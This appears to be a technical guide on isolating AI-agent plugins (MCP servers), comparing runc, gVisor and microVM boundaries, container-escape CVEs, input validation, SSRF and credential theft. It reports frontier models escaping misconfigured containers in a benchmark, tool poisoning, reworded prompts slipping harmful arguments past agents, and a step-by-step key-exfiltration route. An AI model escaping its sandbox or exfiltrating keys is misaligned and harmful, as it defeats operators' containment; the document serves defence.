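When the converter opens a file in a container started by runc, the processor switches to the host's kernel. The kernel runs the seccomp filter, looks up the path in the converter's mount namespace, checks permissions and Landlock rules, and returns a file descriptor. runc isn't involved, because it finished its work when the converter started.

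gVisor, which Google developed, replaces most of that path. Its main component is the Sentry, a program written in Go that implements the Linux system calls itself. gVisor's *Security Model* and related pages describe the following route:

1. The converter makes the system call, and gVisor redirects it to the Sentry. The default method for this, called systrap, uses seccomp.
2. The Sentry looks up the path and checks permissions with its own code.
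3. The Sentry can't open files on the host, so it sends a request through a socket to the Gofer, a companion process with slightly greater rights.
4. The Gofer opens the lease with an ordinary call to the host's kernel and may pass the descriptor to the Sentry.
5. The Sentry gives the converter a descriptor of its own. When the converter later calls `read`, the Sentry reads from the host's file on its behalf.

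The converter's system calls never continue into the host's kernel, so the race between check and use that a badly written supervisor allows can't occur here. The `directfs` option changes step 3 by letting the Sentry open files itself, so an operator should find out whether it is on.

Firecracker is a virtual machine monitor, a host process that runs a virtual machine and imitates its devices. It relies on KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that uses the processor's virtualization features. The same request takes this route:

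1. The converter calls the kernel of the virtual machine, known as the guest kernel, which looks up the path and checks permissions as on any Linux system.
2. If the guest kernel doesn't have the file's data in memory, it asks its virtual disk for certain numbered blocks.
3. The processor leaves the virtual machine, and KVM passes the request to the Firecracker process.
4. Firecracker reads the blocks from a disk image, which is a file on the host, and the guest kernel finds the lease in them.

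The name `lease.pdf` never reaches the host. Firecracker gives the guest a disk rather than a shared directory, so a launcher has to put the lease on a disk image beforehand and collect the text afterwards. This is inconvenient, but the converter can't open the salary list if the image contains only the lease. Kata Containers runs standard container images in small virtual machines, one per container according to Zhan and colleagues, and can share host directories with them. The code that shares the directories then also becomes part of the boundary.

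### The code that has to be correct

| Boundary | Code on which it depends | What hostile code in the plugin usually needs |
|---|---|---|
| runc container | The host kernel code behind every allowed system call; runc during set-up | One flaw in that code |
| gVisor | The Sentry and Gofer; behind them, the host kernel code for the few calls they make | A flaw in the Sentry and another in the host's defences around it |
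| Firecracker or Kata | The processor's virtualization features, KVM and the monitor's imitation of devices | Control of the guest kernel and a flaw in KVM or the monitor |

The middle column omits the guest kernel for virtual machines because the design assumes that an attacker may control it. *Running RL agents in secure sandboxes*, a post by the sandbox vendor Blaxel, quotes Firecracker's design documentation as treating all guest processor threads as if they ran malicious code.

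Sources disagree about whether a virtual machine is safer than gVisor. Zhan and colleagues consider gVisor weaker because it relies on the host's operating system. *Goldilocks Isolation* (Moore and Zenla, 2025) agrees, but its authors' company sells Edera, a competing product based on virtual machines. The paper also notes that KVM is part of the Linux kernel, and cites attacks on Kata and Firecracker that made the monitor forward harmful operations to the host. According to gVisor's documentation, code that emulates devices can be more complex than a simple system call, and virtualization hardware alone doesn't make a system more secure. None of these comparisons counts successful attacks on each boundary. The practical difference may be that a Firecracker guest can use all of Linux while the host exposes only a small set of devices, whereas gVisor's Sentry has to reimplement everything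 that its programs use.

None of the three boundaries stops every leak of information through shared hardware or memory. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) finds leaks between containers and between virtual machines through the page cache, where the host's kernel keeps recently used file data. A neighbour can learn something about which shared files a program uses. gVisor's *Resource Model* confirms that several sandboxes can share the same host memory for a file. Customers who mustn't learn anything about each other should therefore at least have separate files and, in the strictest cases, separate machines.

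### Flaws in runc and in the kernel

Several vulnerabilities have let programs break out of containers, some through runc and others through the kernel:

| Vulnerability | Class | Layer that failed | Would a default seccomp profile have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| runc, 2019 (CVE-2019-5736) | A container could overwrite the runc program on the host | Container runtime | No |
| runc, 2024 (CVE-2024-21626) | runc left a descriptor for a host directory open | Container runtime | No |
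| runc, 2025 (CVE-2025-31133 and two related flaws) | runc mishandled links and races while preparing special files | Container runtime | No |
| CVE-2022-0185 | Arithmetic error in the code that configures file systems | Kernel | Yes |
| CVE-2022-0492 | Missing permission check in cgroups | Kernel | Probably |
| CVE-2022-0847, "Dirty Pipe" | Pipes kept old values, which let programs change read-only files | Kernel | No |
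| CVE-2026-31431 | Flaw in the kernel's cryptographic interface | Kernel | Only since Docker added a rule for it |

A seccomp filter could do little about the runc flaws because runc, which is trusted and has extensive rights, either did the damage itself or left something open that a container could use with ordinary file calls. Keeping runc up to date is the main defence. A user namespace also limits the damage in some cases.

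Seccomp can block an attack on these kernel flaws only if the attack needs a system call that few programs use. CVE-2022-0185 needed `unshare`, which Docker blocks, while Dirty Pipe needed only pipes and common file operations. Docker added its rule against the cryptographic interface in response to the vulnerability, which shows the weakness of a general list. The converter's own profile would have blocked that interface from the start, because it permits only internet sockets.

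Moore and Zenla examined seven container escapes from 2022 to 2024, including four of the flaws in the table, and concluded that their virtual machines would have contained all seven. They explain three cases in detail. Their reasoning relies mainly on the guest's separate kernel and file system, so it should also apply to Kata and Firecracker. An attacker might still take over the guest and anything inside it, including the lease.

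### Settings that cancel isolation

An operator can undo a container's isolation with one line of configuration that turns on privileged mode. This mode gives the container all capabilities and access to the host's devices, and turns off its seccomp filter. A malicious converter would then have almost the same power as the host's administrator.

If the operator mounts their whole home directory to avoid copying documents into `/srv/convert/in`, the converter can open the login keys with an ordinary `openat` call. Neither gVisor nor a virtual machine with the same shared directory would prevent this, because the operator has permitted the access.

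Docker takes commands through a local socket, and some tools request access to it to manage containers. Any program with this access can make Docker start another container with any mounts and privileges, which amounts to having administrator rights on the host. *Using Containers to Secure Your MCP Infrastructure* (Oliveira and Fiser, 2025) advises operators never to mount the Docker socket, the SSH agent, cloud login profiles or the home directory in an MCP server's container. It also warns against host networking, which removes the separate network namespace.

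Help Net Security's *Breaking out* describes tests with SandboxEscapeBench (2026), a benchmark from the University of Oxford and the AI Security Institute. In these tests, frontier models escaped from containers with well-known configuration mistakes but solved none of the scenarios that required a kernel exploit.

gVisor makes some dangerous-looking settings less harmful. Perot and Chen (2026), in *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, ran an agent as the administrator and gave another container every capability. Inside gVisor, these rights apply only to the Sentry's imitation of a Linux system and confer nothing on the host. An operator who later runs the same command with runc, however, grants the capabilities for real.

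### Compatibility

Because the Sentry reimplements Linux, some programs behave differently in it. Tan, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent*, describe the largest published comparison. Tencent ran 74,379 software tests from ten collections under both runc and gVisor, and gVisor published the results on its blog:

| Tests passed | Share |
|---|---|
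| runc | 86.78% |
| gVisor before Tencent's fixes | 85.18% |
| gVisor after the fixes | 86.91% |

About 13% of the tests failed even under runc, mostly because the tests were faulty or parts of their environment were missing. Without that comparison, an engineer might have blamed gVisor for these failures too. The final difference of 0.13 percentage points is too small to show that gVisor runs programs better than Linux. In one collection of 7,046 tests, the fixes raised gVisor's result from 20.49% to 26.81%, still slightly below runc's 27.73%.

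A few root causes explained many of the failures. gVisor lacked some system calls and system files, and sometimes returned different error codes than Linux. One difference in `poll`, a call that waits for input, made the terminal program `tmux` use 96.6% of a processor core while idle. Slower system calls also exposed timing bugs in programs that had rarely failed on Linux. The figures come from a satisfied user writing on the project's own blog, but the number of tests makes them more informative than a list of supported programs.

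According to gVisor's list of known gaps, the Sentry doesn't directly support ordinary disk file systems such as ext4, and it doesn't enforce cgroup limits between processes inside one sandbox. A cgroup on the host can limit the whole sandbox, but an extractor inside it could still use all the memory that the converter needs. Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox* notes that the usual way of forwarding a network port to a container doesn't work with gVisor or Kata, so Agent Sandbox users have to go through a separate router.

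The change of kernel also affects the converter's other restrictions. When its launcher checks whether Landlock is available, the Sentry or the virtual machine's guest kernel handles the check instead of the host's kernel. Even if the host has the newest version of Landlock, the plugin's environment may not support it. The launcher won't start the converter if a required restriction is missing, so the operator has to test the converter behind the chosen boundary and, if necessary, replace the missing rule with a narrower mount.

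A virtual machine runs a real Linux kernel, so most Linux programs should work in it unchanged. Problems are more common when the user wants to share files or network access with the guest. *SideKernel* (2026) tested 23 everyday capabilities in five microVM sandboxes for coding agents on macOS. Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel itself passed 19, and the other three passed 12. The tests measured usability, not security, and the products have different purposes.

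A rented cloud server is usually a virtual machine already, so running another inside it requires nested virtualization, which not every provider offers. Tencent chose gVisor partly because it runs in ordinary rented machines. Moore and Zenla reported in early 2025 that Amazon's cheapest servers without a virtualization layer cost more than $4 an hour, compared with less than one cent for its smallest virtual machine.

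### Access to a graphics processor

The converter sends its page images to a remote service, but a version that recognized text locally might need a graphics processor (GPU). In an ordinary container, that version would directly call the GPU driver in the host's kernel, which is a large piece of code. A seccomp profile can hardly filter these calls, because the driver takes its commands through `ioctl` with most of the details behind pointers, which seccomp cannot follow.

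gVisor doesn't remove this exposure. gVisor's *GPU Support* explains that a component called nvproxy forwards the plugin's `ioctl` calls straight to the host's NVIDIA driver. The original proposal, gVisor's *Nvidia Driver Proxy* (2023), explicitly excludes any isolation between GPU programs beyond what the driver and the hardware provide. The method works well in practice. Perot and Chen ran language models inside gVisor on a machine with eight NVIDIA GPUs. But a flaw in the forwarded part of the driver would expose the host as it would with runc.

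An operator can also assign a whole GPU to a virtual machine, so that the driver runs in the guest. Kata supports this with some virtual machine monitors, while Firecracker has traditionally left GPUs out of its small set of devices. The GPU stays reserved until the virtual machine stops, which is wasteful for a plugin that runs for a few seconds at a time.

### Start-up time

Measurements from different machines are hard to compare. *Docker Containers vs. Virtual Machines* (2026) lists storage, network mode, processor assignment and the difference between cold and warm starts among the reasons, and recommends identical hardware for any serious comparison. Moore and Zenla measured four systems on one server with an eight-core Intel processor, using images that were already on the machine:

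| | Docker with runc | gVisor | Kata | Firecracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time until the container runs | 572 ms | 684 ms | 1,913 ms | 2,422 ms |
| Prime-number test, events per second | 368 | 367 | 367 | 184 |

Each figure is the average of five runs. Firecracker probably scored low in the prime-number test because the program that connects it to containerd made poor use of the four virtual processors. Even Docker's start-up time varied with the set-up, falling to about 380 ms when the same server ran under Edera's hypervisor.

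Firecracker's 2.4 seconds includes everything up to a running container. *Tracekit Box* (2026) reports that booting the virtual machine itself takes only the low hundreds of milliseconds. The operator can eliminate much of the remaining time by building a disk image that starts the converter directly.

Docker's own work also accounts for most of a container's startup time. Khan measured a startup time of 568 ms for a small image on an SSD and 1,157 ms on a hard disk, but creating the namespaces took only about 8 ms. This helps explain how Sandlock can start a confined program in about 6 ms.

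A system can avoid most start-up work by restoring a snapshot, a saved copy of a running program's memory. Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Readie*, restored 50 container snapshots of different sizes and fitted a line to the results:

*T* = 0.32 s + 0.0031 s × *S*

*S* is the snapshot's size in megabytes. A converter with 100 MB of saved memory would be ready in about 0.63 seconds. Startup takes longest when the image isn't on the machine yet. A container with several large Python packages took 17.4 seconds to become ready, including 15.0 seconds to download and unpack the layer that held the packages.

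### Memory and input/output

A container uses little extra memory because it doesn't need a second kernel, but it may still duplicate data. Khan found that three identical web server containers used three times the memory of one, with no saving from shared files.

gVisor adds a small, mostly fixed amount for each sandbox, according to gVisor's *Performance Guide*. Blaxel puts Firecracker's overhead below 5 MiB per virtual machine. That figure can mislead, since the guest kernel and the programs also need memory, and the host may not get it back when they finish. Wu, Liao and Gu (2026), in *Tide*, found that a virtual machine kept the memory of its busiest moment long after a tool had exited. Their modified system reports to the host which memory the guest no longer needs. In six tasks with three coding agents, it reduced the memory in use by 34% to 45% and made the agents 1% to 5% slower.

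gVisor adds almost no time to pure calculation, as the prime-number test shows, but it slows programs that make many system calls. In Moore and Zenla's test of 10,000 requests to the web server nginx, Docker took 15 ms and gVisor took 220 ms. Building a Linux kernel took at least 1.5 times as long with gVisor or Kata as with Docker. Some individual system calls ran faster in Kata and Firecracker than in Docker, probably because the guest kernel handles them without involving the host.

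*Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a sandbox for healthcare agents, gives figures closer to a plugin's ordinary work. gVisor added about 2 to 5 ms to each new TCP connection and 20% to 40% to the time for sequential file reads. The converter's user would hardly notice the difference, because the converter opens a few connections and reads one document per call, then spends most of its time rendering pages and waiting for the recognition service.

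The location the converter writes to can affect its speed more than the choice of boundary. In Khan's tests on an SSD, the median speed for writing a 256 MB file was 1.1 MB per second in the container's layered file system and 194 MB per second in a separate volume. The results for the layered file system varied very widely, so the ratio may not hold on other machines. The converter's command avoids writing output to the layered file system by mounting `/work/out` from the host.

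### Confining the agent, the plugin or the call

An operator also has to decide what to put inside one boundary. Many cloud services give each agent one microVM that holds the program that calls the model, the user's files and all the tools, which Wu and colleagues describe as the usual arrangement on such platforms. The microVM protects the provider and its other customers, but a malicious converter inside it shares a kernel and files with the agent. If another tool is allowed to contact any website, the converter probably can too.

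If each plugin has its own sandbox, the converter's sandbox can have only the converter's short list of permissions, and the agent stays outside. Kubernetes documents a similar design for training agents, in which a trusted process sends model-written code to a separate gVisor sandbox. But calls can share state if the sandbox keeps running between them. A document that takes over the converter on Monday could still control it on Tuesday, when the user converts the salary list. Sivaraman and colleagues also warn that requests that share live memory may be less isolated from each other.

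A new sandbox for every call removes this problem, provided that the calls don't share a writable directory. The cost is easy to calculate. An agent that makes 600 calls in a long task would spend the following time on start-up alone:

| Method | Time per call | 600 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Sandlock, new process | 6 ms | 3.6 s |
| MicroVM, boot only | about 300 ms | 180 s |
| E2B, restored microVM snapshot | 425 ms | 255 s |
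| Docker | 572 ms | 343 s |
| gVisor | 684 ms | 411 s |
| Kata | 1,913 ms | 1,148 s |
| Firecracker with containerd | 2,422 ms | 1,453 s |

The figures come from different machines, and the 300 ms is rounded from the boot times in *Tracekit Box*. The snapshot figure comes from *DeltaBox* (2026), which also reports that E2B, a commercial sandbox service, took 1,072 ms to save a snapshot. Another product, CubeSandbox, took 840 ms to save one and 644 ms to restore it. If every call starts from the same clean state, the operator needs to save the snapshot only once.

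Whether 180 seconds is too much depends on how long each call runs. If each conversion takes ten seconds, 600 conversions take 100 minutes, and starting a new virtual machine for each one adds 3%. For a Python command that runs for 50 ms, a 300 ms start-up takes six times as long as the command itself. An operator can hide the delay by starting sandboxes in advance, but idle sandboxes occupy memory.

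The converter can run in a long-lived container as a new process for each call. A small trusted program in the container keeps the MCP connection open and starts each process with Landlock rules for that one document and a private temporary directory. This adds a few milliseconds to each call. A malicious document can't influence the next conversion unless it exploits the shared kernel or the trusted program. Replacing the whole container once a day, or after any crash, limits how long such an attack would last.

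### Containers in published MCP servers

In 2025, many published MCP servers had no container set-up. Oliveira and Fiser, of the security company Trend Micro, analysed about 22,000 repositories listed in public MCP marketplaces. Only 5,414 of them, about a quarter, contained a Dockerfile, the set of instructions from which Docker builds an image. Of these, 1,276 specified a user with few rights and 96 specified the administrator. The other 4,042 or so used whatever user their base image specified, commonly the administrator.

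A Dockerfile doesn't show how people run a server. Some users may set a different account on the command line, as the converter's command does, and others may run the program without its container. The number of servers has also grown since the survey. Still, a user who starts one of these images with default settings will probably run the server as the administrator, with Docker's 14 capabilities.

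The survey also found 746 listings whose repositories had disappeared or become private. If the original owner has given up the account name, someone else can register it and publish a malicious program at the same address. A container would limit what that program could do, but it wouldn't reveal that the author had changed.

### Which boundary to choose

The choice depends on who wrote the plugin, who else uses the machine and what an escape would expose. On a private computer, the converter's author may be trustworthy, but the documents come from strangers, so the operator should treat the extractor as hostile code. gVisor suits the extractor well because the extractor makes few system calls and gVisor takes only about 110 ms longer than Docker to start. If the launcher's Landlock rules don't work under gVisor, a carefully configured container is the alternative.

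| Who wrote the plugin | Who shares the machine | What is at stake | Suitable boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user or a colleague, for trusted files only | Nobody else | Ordinary working files | Landlock and a seccomp profile; a container if convenient |
| A known supplier | Nobody else | Private documents | Container with no capabilities, an ordinary user and its own seccomp profile |
| A known supplier, but the plugin parses files from strangers | Colleagues | Private documents and login keys | gVisor, with a new process for each call |
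| An unknown author, or a language model | Nobody else | Private documents and login keys | gVisor or a microVM, with a new sandbox for each task |
| Anybody | Customers who don't trust each other | Other customers' data | A microVM for each customer, with no shared files |
| An unknown author | Any other users | Secrets whose loss nobody could repair | A microVM on a separate machine that holds none of those secrets |

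## Checking tool inputs before the plugin acts

Input validation checks the arguments an agent passes to a plugin before the plugin uses them. When the agent calls the converter with `/work/in/lease.pdf` and `de`, the validator can take into account that the tool converts documents and that `de` stands for German. The sandbox acts later, when the converter makes system calls such as `openat` or `connect`. Its kernel rules can't take into account the tool's purpose or the meaning of its arguments, but they still apply after an attacker has taken over the converter.

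Validation mainly prevents taint-style vulnerabilities, in which an attacker-influenced value reaches a sensitive operation, such as opening a file or starting a program, without an adequate check. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examined 53 known vulnerabilities in 45 MCP servers and classed 43 of the vulnerabilities as taint-style.

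The converter's checks belong in the trusted launcher that starts a new converter process for each call. The launcher never parses a document, so a malicious PDF has little chance of disabling the checks.

### Types, lengths and fixed choices

The argument schemas that an MCP server publishes are in JSON Schema, a standard format for describing what a JSON value may contain. The converter's schema could be:

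```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "path": { "type": "string", "maxLength": 200,
              "pattern": "^/work/in/[^/]+\\.pdf$" },
    "language": { "enum": ["de", "en", "fr", "pl"] }
  },
  "required": ["path", "language"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The `enum` line allows only four language codes, and the last line rejects any argument that isn't defined in the schema. The pattern accepts only PDF files directly inside `/work/in`, because `[^/]+` doesn't match a slash. Without `^` and `$`, JSON Schema would accept a match anywhere in the text. If the tool also took a page number, the schema could set a minimum and maximum for it.

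The launcher has to run a validator on every call, because publishing a schema doesn't enforce it. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that 83 of the 414 internet-facing MCP servers tested let requests bypass the schema or accepted malformed protocol messages. The launcher should also limit the length of each incoming line, since it has to read and parse the whole message before the validator can examine any argument.

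*A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025), which covers 8,401 projects, found promising use of input-validation frameworks in some programming languages. These frameworks mostly check types and formats, while semantic validation also checks whether a value makes sense for the operation. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a server for project messages that accepted a URL as a string, extracted what should have been a project number, and put it into a file path without checking that it was a number. An attacker could therefore reach files outside the intended directory with an argument that matched the schema.

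### Keeping a path inside the workspace

*Takedown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports 15 security issues in eight coding agents, including file operations outside the agent's workspace. A pattern alone can't prevent such operations because it tests only the text of a path. For example, `/work/in/lease.pdf` matches the converter's pattern even if it is a symbolic link to a login key.

Many programs check a path by resolving all links and `..` components, comparing the result with the permitted directory, and then opening the file. The comparison is easy to get wrong. A program that checks only that the path begins with `/work/in` also accepts `/work/internal/plan.pdf`. Even a correct comparison leaves a check-to-use race, because another program could replace the file with a link just before the first program opens it.

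The system call `openat2`, available since Linux 5.6, removes this race by having the kernel apply the restriction while it resolves the path:

```c
int dir = open("/work/in", O_PATH | O_DIRECTORY | O_CLOEXEC);
struct open_how how = {
    .flags   = O_RDONLY | O_NONBLOCK,
    .resolve = RESOLVE_BENEATH | RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS
};
int doc = syscall(SYS_openat2, dir, "lease.pdf", &how, sizeof(how));
```

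The launcher removes `/work/in/` from the argument and passes only the rest, since `RESOLVE_BENEATH` rejects absolute paths. `O_NONBLOCK` prevents a named pipe in the directory from making the launcher wait. The Linux manual's *openat2(2)* describes these restrictions:

| Flag | Effect | Use for the converter |
|---|---|---|
| `RESOLVE_BENEATH` | Refuses a path if any step leads outside the starting directory | Yes |
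| `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT` | Treats the starting directory as `/`, so absolute paths stay inside it | No, because an absolute path here is an error |
| `RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS` | Refuses special links, mostly in `/proc`, which can lead out of a container | `RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS` includes it |
| `RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS` | Refuses every symbolic link | Yes, if users store documents as ordinary files |
| `RESOLVE_NO_XDEV` | Refuses to cross into another mounted file system | Optional |

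If a path leads outside the directory, the call fails with `EXDEV`. It fails with `EAGAIN` if the kernel couldn't rule out an escape through `..`, perhaps because another program was moving directories at the time. The launcher can then retry a few times before refusing the request. Like Landlock, these flags don't detect a hard link to a private file.

After opening the document, the launcher can call `fstat` on the descriptor to check that it refers to a regular file of acceptable size. It then passes the descriptor to the converter, which no longer needs permission to open anything in `/work/in`.

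The flags restrict only a program that sets them. The Linux manual describes them as a way for trusted programs to handle untrusted paths, and a malicious converter could call `openat` instead. Landlock is still necessary to restrict what the converter itself can open.

The converter's seccomp profile also needs a change because it blocks `openat2`, and Docker applies the profile to every process in the container, including the launcher. The operator can allow `openat2` in the container's profile and, before the converter loads, have the launcher install a second filter that blocks it. Anyone who runs the container under gVisor should first test `openat2` under gVisor.

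### Starting the extractor without a shell

Command injection accounted for 27 of the 53 vulnerabilities that Shi and colleagues collected, more than any other class. It usually occurs when a plugin inserts an argument into a command line and passes that line to a shell. The shell treats characters such as semicolons and quotation marks as instructions, so part of a file name can become a command. A program can try to escape these characters, but the correct method depends on the shell and on where the value appears in the line.

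Avoiding the shell is safer. The system call `execve` takes a program's path and a list of separate arguments, and the kernel passes each argument to the new program unchanged. A semicolon in a file name is then treated as an ordinary character. The called program may still mistake an argument that begins with a hyphen for an option. The converter avoids this problem too, because the extractor reads the document from standard input and nothing from the tool call appears on its command line.

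The kernel can enforce the same rule. The converter's Landlock rules let it execute only its own program files, the extractor and the system's program loader. If a later version of the converter tried to start a shell, the call would fail, and the mistake would show up in the first test.

Sun and colleagues found a severe case in bytebot, a popular open-source desktop agent. One of its tools put a file's destination path into a shell command that ran with administrator rights. An attacker could use this flaw to gain full control inside the Docker container where the tools ran. Only the container's other restrictions would then protect the host.

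### Web addresses

The converter doesn't accept web addresses, but a version that downloaded documents would have to check where each address leads. Otherwise, an attacker could make the plugin fetch pages from the user's private network, a flaw known as server-side request forgery (SSRF).

Shi and colleagues describe such a flaw in Markdownify, an MCP server that converts web pages and documents to Markdown. At first, the tool checked only that the URL wasn't empty. A patch then restricted URLs to HTTP and HTTPS and blocked private network addresses. A user later pointed out that the new check was minimal and could be bypassed in ways inherited from another project.

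A check on the text of a URL is insufficient because a host name that looks public can resolve to a private address. A safer procedure has four steps:

1. Accept only HTTPS addresses.
2. Look up the host name once, and refuse the request if any of the resulting addresses is private, local or reserved.
3. Connect to one of the addresses just checked, and use the host name only to verify the server's certificate.
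4. Repeat these checks for every redirect.

If the download library looks up the name again in step 3, an attacker who controls the name's DNS records can return a different address the second time, which is another check-to-use race. A supervisor that makes the connection itself avoids the race, even for parts of the plugin that skip the check.

### Relying on the model to refuse

In tests by Sun and colleagues, language model agents often removed or escaped suspicious characters in a tool call's arguments before sending it. But the researchers could often get a harmful value through unchanged by rewording the request several times.

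Shi and colleagues tried to make models more careful. Their method, SpellSmith, adds warnings about likely vulnerabilities to each tool's description and asks the model to reconsider a call before making it. They tested it on GPT-4o with 792 attack prompts based on real vulnerabilities. The table shows the share of test cases in which at least one attack succeeded:

| Warning in the tool description | Without reconsidering | With reconsidering |
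|---|---|---|
| None | 63.89% | 3.16% |
| General warning about this type of flaw | 28.41% | 1.52% |
| Warning about the wrong flaw | 12.75% | 0.51% |
| Warning about the flaw that SpellSmith identified | 9.09% | 0.13% |

Even a warning about the wrong flaw worked better than a general one, so much of the benefit may come from making the model more suspicious. These results cover only attacks, so they don't show how many legitimate calls the model would refuse. SpellSmith could help users who can't change a server's code, but a check in the launcher is more dependable because it treats the same arguments the same way, however persuasive the prompt was.

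### Four requests through both controls

If the agent asks for `/work/in/../private/keys.pdf`, the schema's pattern rejects the path because of its extra slashes. Without the schema, `RESOLVE_BENEATH` would reject it. If the launcher had no checks at all, Landlock would stop the converter from opening the file, which probably wouldn't be in the container anyway. Validation produces a more useful error because the launcher can report that the tool accepts only documents in `/work/in`.

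The next request names `/work/in/lease.pdf`, a correctly formed PDF whose contents exploit a flaw in the extractor. Every argument is valid. To detect the attack, the launcher would have to parse the PDF itself, and its parser could also have flaws. The sandbox doesn't prevent the exploit either, but it confines the attacker to a process that can't use the network, start another program or open another document. The attacker can still falsify the text that the extractor returns.

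The third request overwrites the wrong file. The converter normally can't change existing files, but suppose its operator has relaxed that rule so users can repeat a conversion. The tool now has an `output` argument and may replace text files in `/work/out`. The user wants a new version of `lease.txt`, but the agent names `salaries.txt`. The name is valid and the kernel allows the change. A check could catch the mistake only with information about which file the user meant. The host could ask the user to confirm the file name. The launcher could also derive the output name from the input, so that `lease.pdf` always becomes `lease.txt`, but the agent could still choose the wrong input.

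Finally, the agent sends a path of 5,000 characters. The schema check rejects it immediately and reports the 200-character limit, so the agent can correct its request. Without this check, the kernel would still refuse to open the file, because Linux doesn't accept paths that long. But by then a badly written plugin might have copied the path into a buffer too small for it and corrupted its own memory. The sandbox could then only limit the damage.

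| Request | Input validation | Sandbox | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path outside `/work/in` | Refuses it and gives the reason | Denies access to the file | Either control stops it |
| Valid PDF that exploits the extractor | Accepts it | Blocks the network, other programs and other documents | Only the sandbox limits the damage |
| Permitted overwrite of the wrong file | Accepts it | Allows it | Neither stops it without knowing what the user wants |
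| Path of 5,000 characters | Refuses it and gives the limit | Refuses to open the file, or limits the damage if memory is already corrupt | Validation stops it earlier and explains why |

### How common these flaws are in MCP servers

Published estimates range from well under 1% to 86% of servers, largely because the studies count different things. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) was the first large survey of open-source servers. *MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026) looked for weaknesses in the code of popular Python servers. Sun and colleagues confirmed each vulnerability by attacking the server through a working agent.

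| Study | Sample | Method | Result | Evidence on false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | 1,899 servers, of which 583 with at least ten GitHub stars went through code analysis | Static analysis with SonarQube | 7.2% had a general vulnerability | Manual check of sampled patterns |
| Kumar and colleagues | 222 Python servers with more than 100 stars | Static analysis with CodeQL and Joern, plus Cisco's MCP scanner | 86.0% had at least one weakness; 82 servers had possible path traversal | No rate given |
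| Sun and colleagues | 39,884 repositories | Static analysis, then attacks on the running server | 106 new vulnerabilities | None among 130 harmless servers |
| *Exposed by Design* | 414 servers on the internet | Tests of running servers | 68 reportable vulnerabilities | 19 public, the others awaiting disclosure |

The 86% figure may overstate the share of servers that an attacker could exploit. It covers 51 kinds of weakness, and about 30% of the individual findings concern missing authorization, which matters less for a local server that only its own client can reach. A language model drafted the Joern queries, and Kumar and colleagues refined them until they ran without errors, but that doesn't show how many of the matches are real flaws.

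Sun and colleagues found 106 vulnerabilities, or one for every 376 repositories. This is a minimum, because their tool detects only command injection, path traversal and SSRF, and the count excludes vulnerabilities that were already known. In a test on 130 servers with known flaws, the tool missed 10, or 7.7%. The test favoured the tool, which had discovered 67 of those 130 flaws itself. If all ten misses were among the other 63 servers, the miss rate for them would be about 16%.

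Two other scanners were unreliable in the same comparison. Cisco's scanner wrongly flagged 24.6% of the harmless servers and missed 73.1% of the vulnerable ones, partly because it relies on tools' descriptions instead of their code. MCPSafetyScanner wrongly flagged 43.1% and missed 63.8%. Chen, An and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Rethinking MCP Security* that it is unclear how reliable scanner-based assessments are.

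Hasan and colleagues report that 5.5% of servers showed tool poisoning, the hiding of harmful instructions in a tool's description. *AgentBound* (2025) notes that this result comes from 73 scanned servers, so 5.5% is about four servers.

Lists of disclosed vulnerabilities show which types researchers find most often, but they don't give a vulnerability rate. Shi and colleagues searched a US government database for "MCP" in February 2026 and judged 35 of the 116 results to be vulnerabilities in open-source MCP servers. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) started with 119 records and kept only 24, although it also counted clients and development kits. Such searches return many unrelated records because MCP also stands for other things. Command injection and path traversal are among the most common types in both collections.

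A clean scan is weak evidence that a plugin is safe, so it is wiser for an operator to assume that an unfamiliar plugin has this kind of flaw and to limit what an attacker could do with it.

### Whether one control can replace the other

A plugin in a strong sandbox can do little harm with a bad argument because it can't reach anything valuable. The sandbox blocks the path outside the workspace, and it is the only control that helps against the malicious PDF. Validation is still useful for the 5,000-character path, which the sandbox rejects late and with little explanation.

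A sandbox offers less protection when a plugin needs access to something valuable. Suppose a plugin searches a customer database and inserts the agent's text directly into its queries. An attacker could use SQL injection to make a query return every customer's record. The sandbox has to allow the database connection, and the kernel can't distinguish a harmful query from a normal one. The plugin therefore has to keep the agent's text separate from the query's commands, and its database account should have access only to the records it needs.

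Validation stops a bad request before any code acts on it, but it shouldn't be the main defence. It doesn't protect against a malicious PDF, and it doesn't restrict a malicious plugin, which can ignore its arguments and read whatever files its process can reach.

Repairs to validation can also be slow and incomplete. Shi and colleagues examined 41 repaired vulnerabilities and found that 4 were still exploitable. The average repair changed 5.5 functions and about 204 lines of code. Repairs took an average of 37 days after disclosure, and unrepaired vulnerabilities had been public for an average of 92 days. A sandbox can limit the damage during that time. Only 2 of the 41 repairs relied on isolation, which suggests that developers rarely use it to fix a reported flaw.

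Neither argument helps with the overwritten salary file. The remedies there are to ask the user or to withdraw the permission to overwrite files.

An operator who installs someone else's plugin should set up the sandbox before adding input validation, because the sandbox works without changes to the plugin's code and also covers undiscovered flaws. A plugin's author can't know whether users will sandbox it, so the author should validate every argument as if there were no sandbox.

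## Keeping credentials out of the plugin's reach

Clause 3 of the converter's permission statement permits sending the API key only to `ocr.example.com`. Once the key is in the converter's memory, neither seccomp, Landlock, nor a supervisor that checks destination addresses can enforce that clause. The operator therefore has to decide whether the converter should hold the key.

### Stealing a key with permitted system calls

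Suppose the converter gets its key in an environment variable, and an attacker has hidden malicious code in one of its libraries. The converter's system call filter allows exactly the calls its work needs. A supervisor also limits its connections to the recognition service and one name server. The malicious code can still take these steps:

| Step | System calls | Why nothing stops it |
|---|---|---|
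| Find the key | None | The kernel copied it into the converter's memory at start-up |
| Encode it as harmless-looking text | None | This is ordinary calculation |
| Put it in the converted document | `openat`, `write` | The converter may create a file in `/work/out` |
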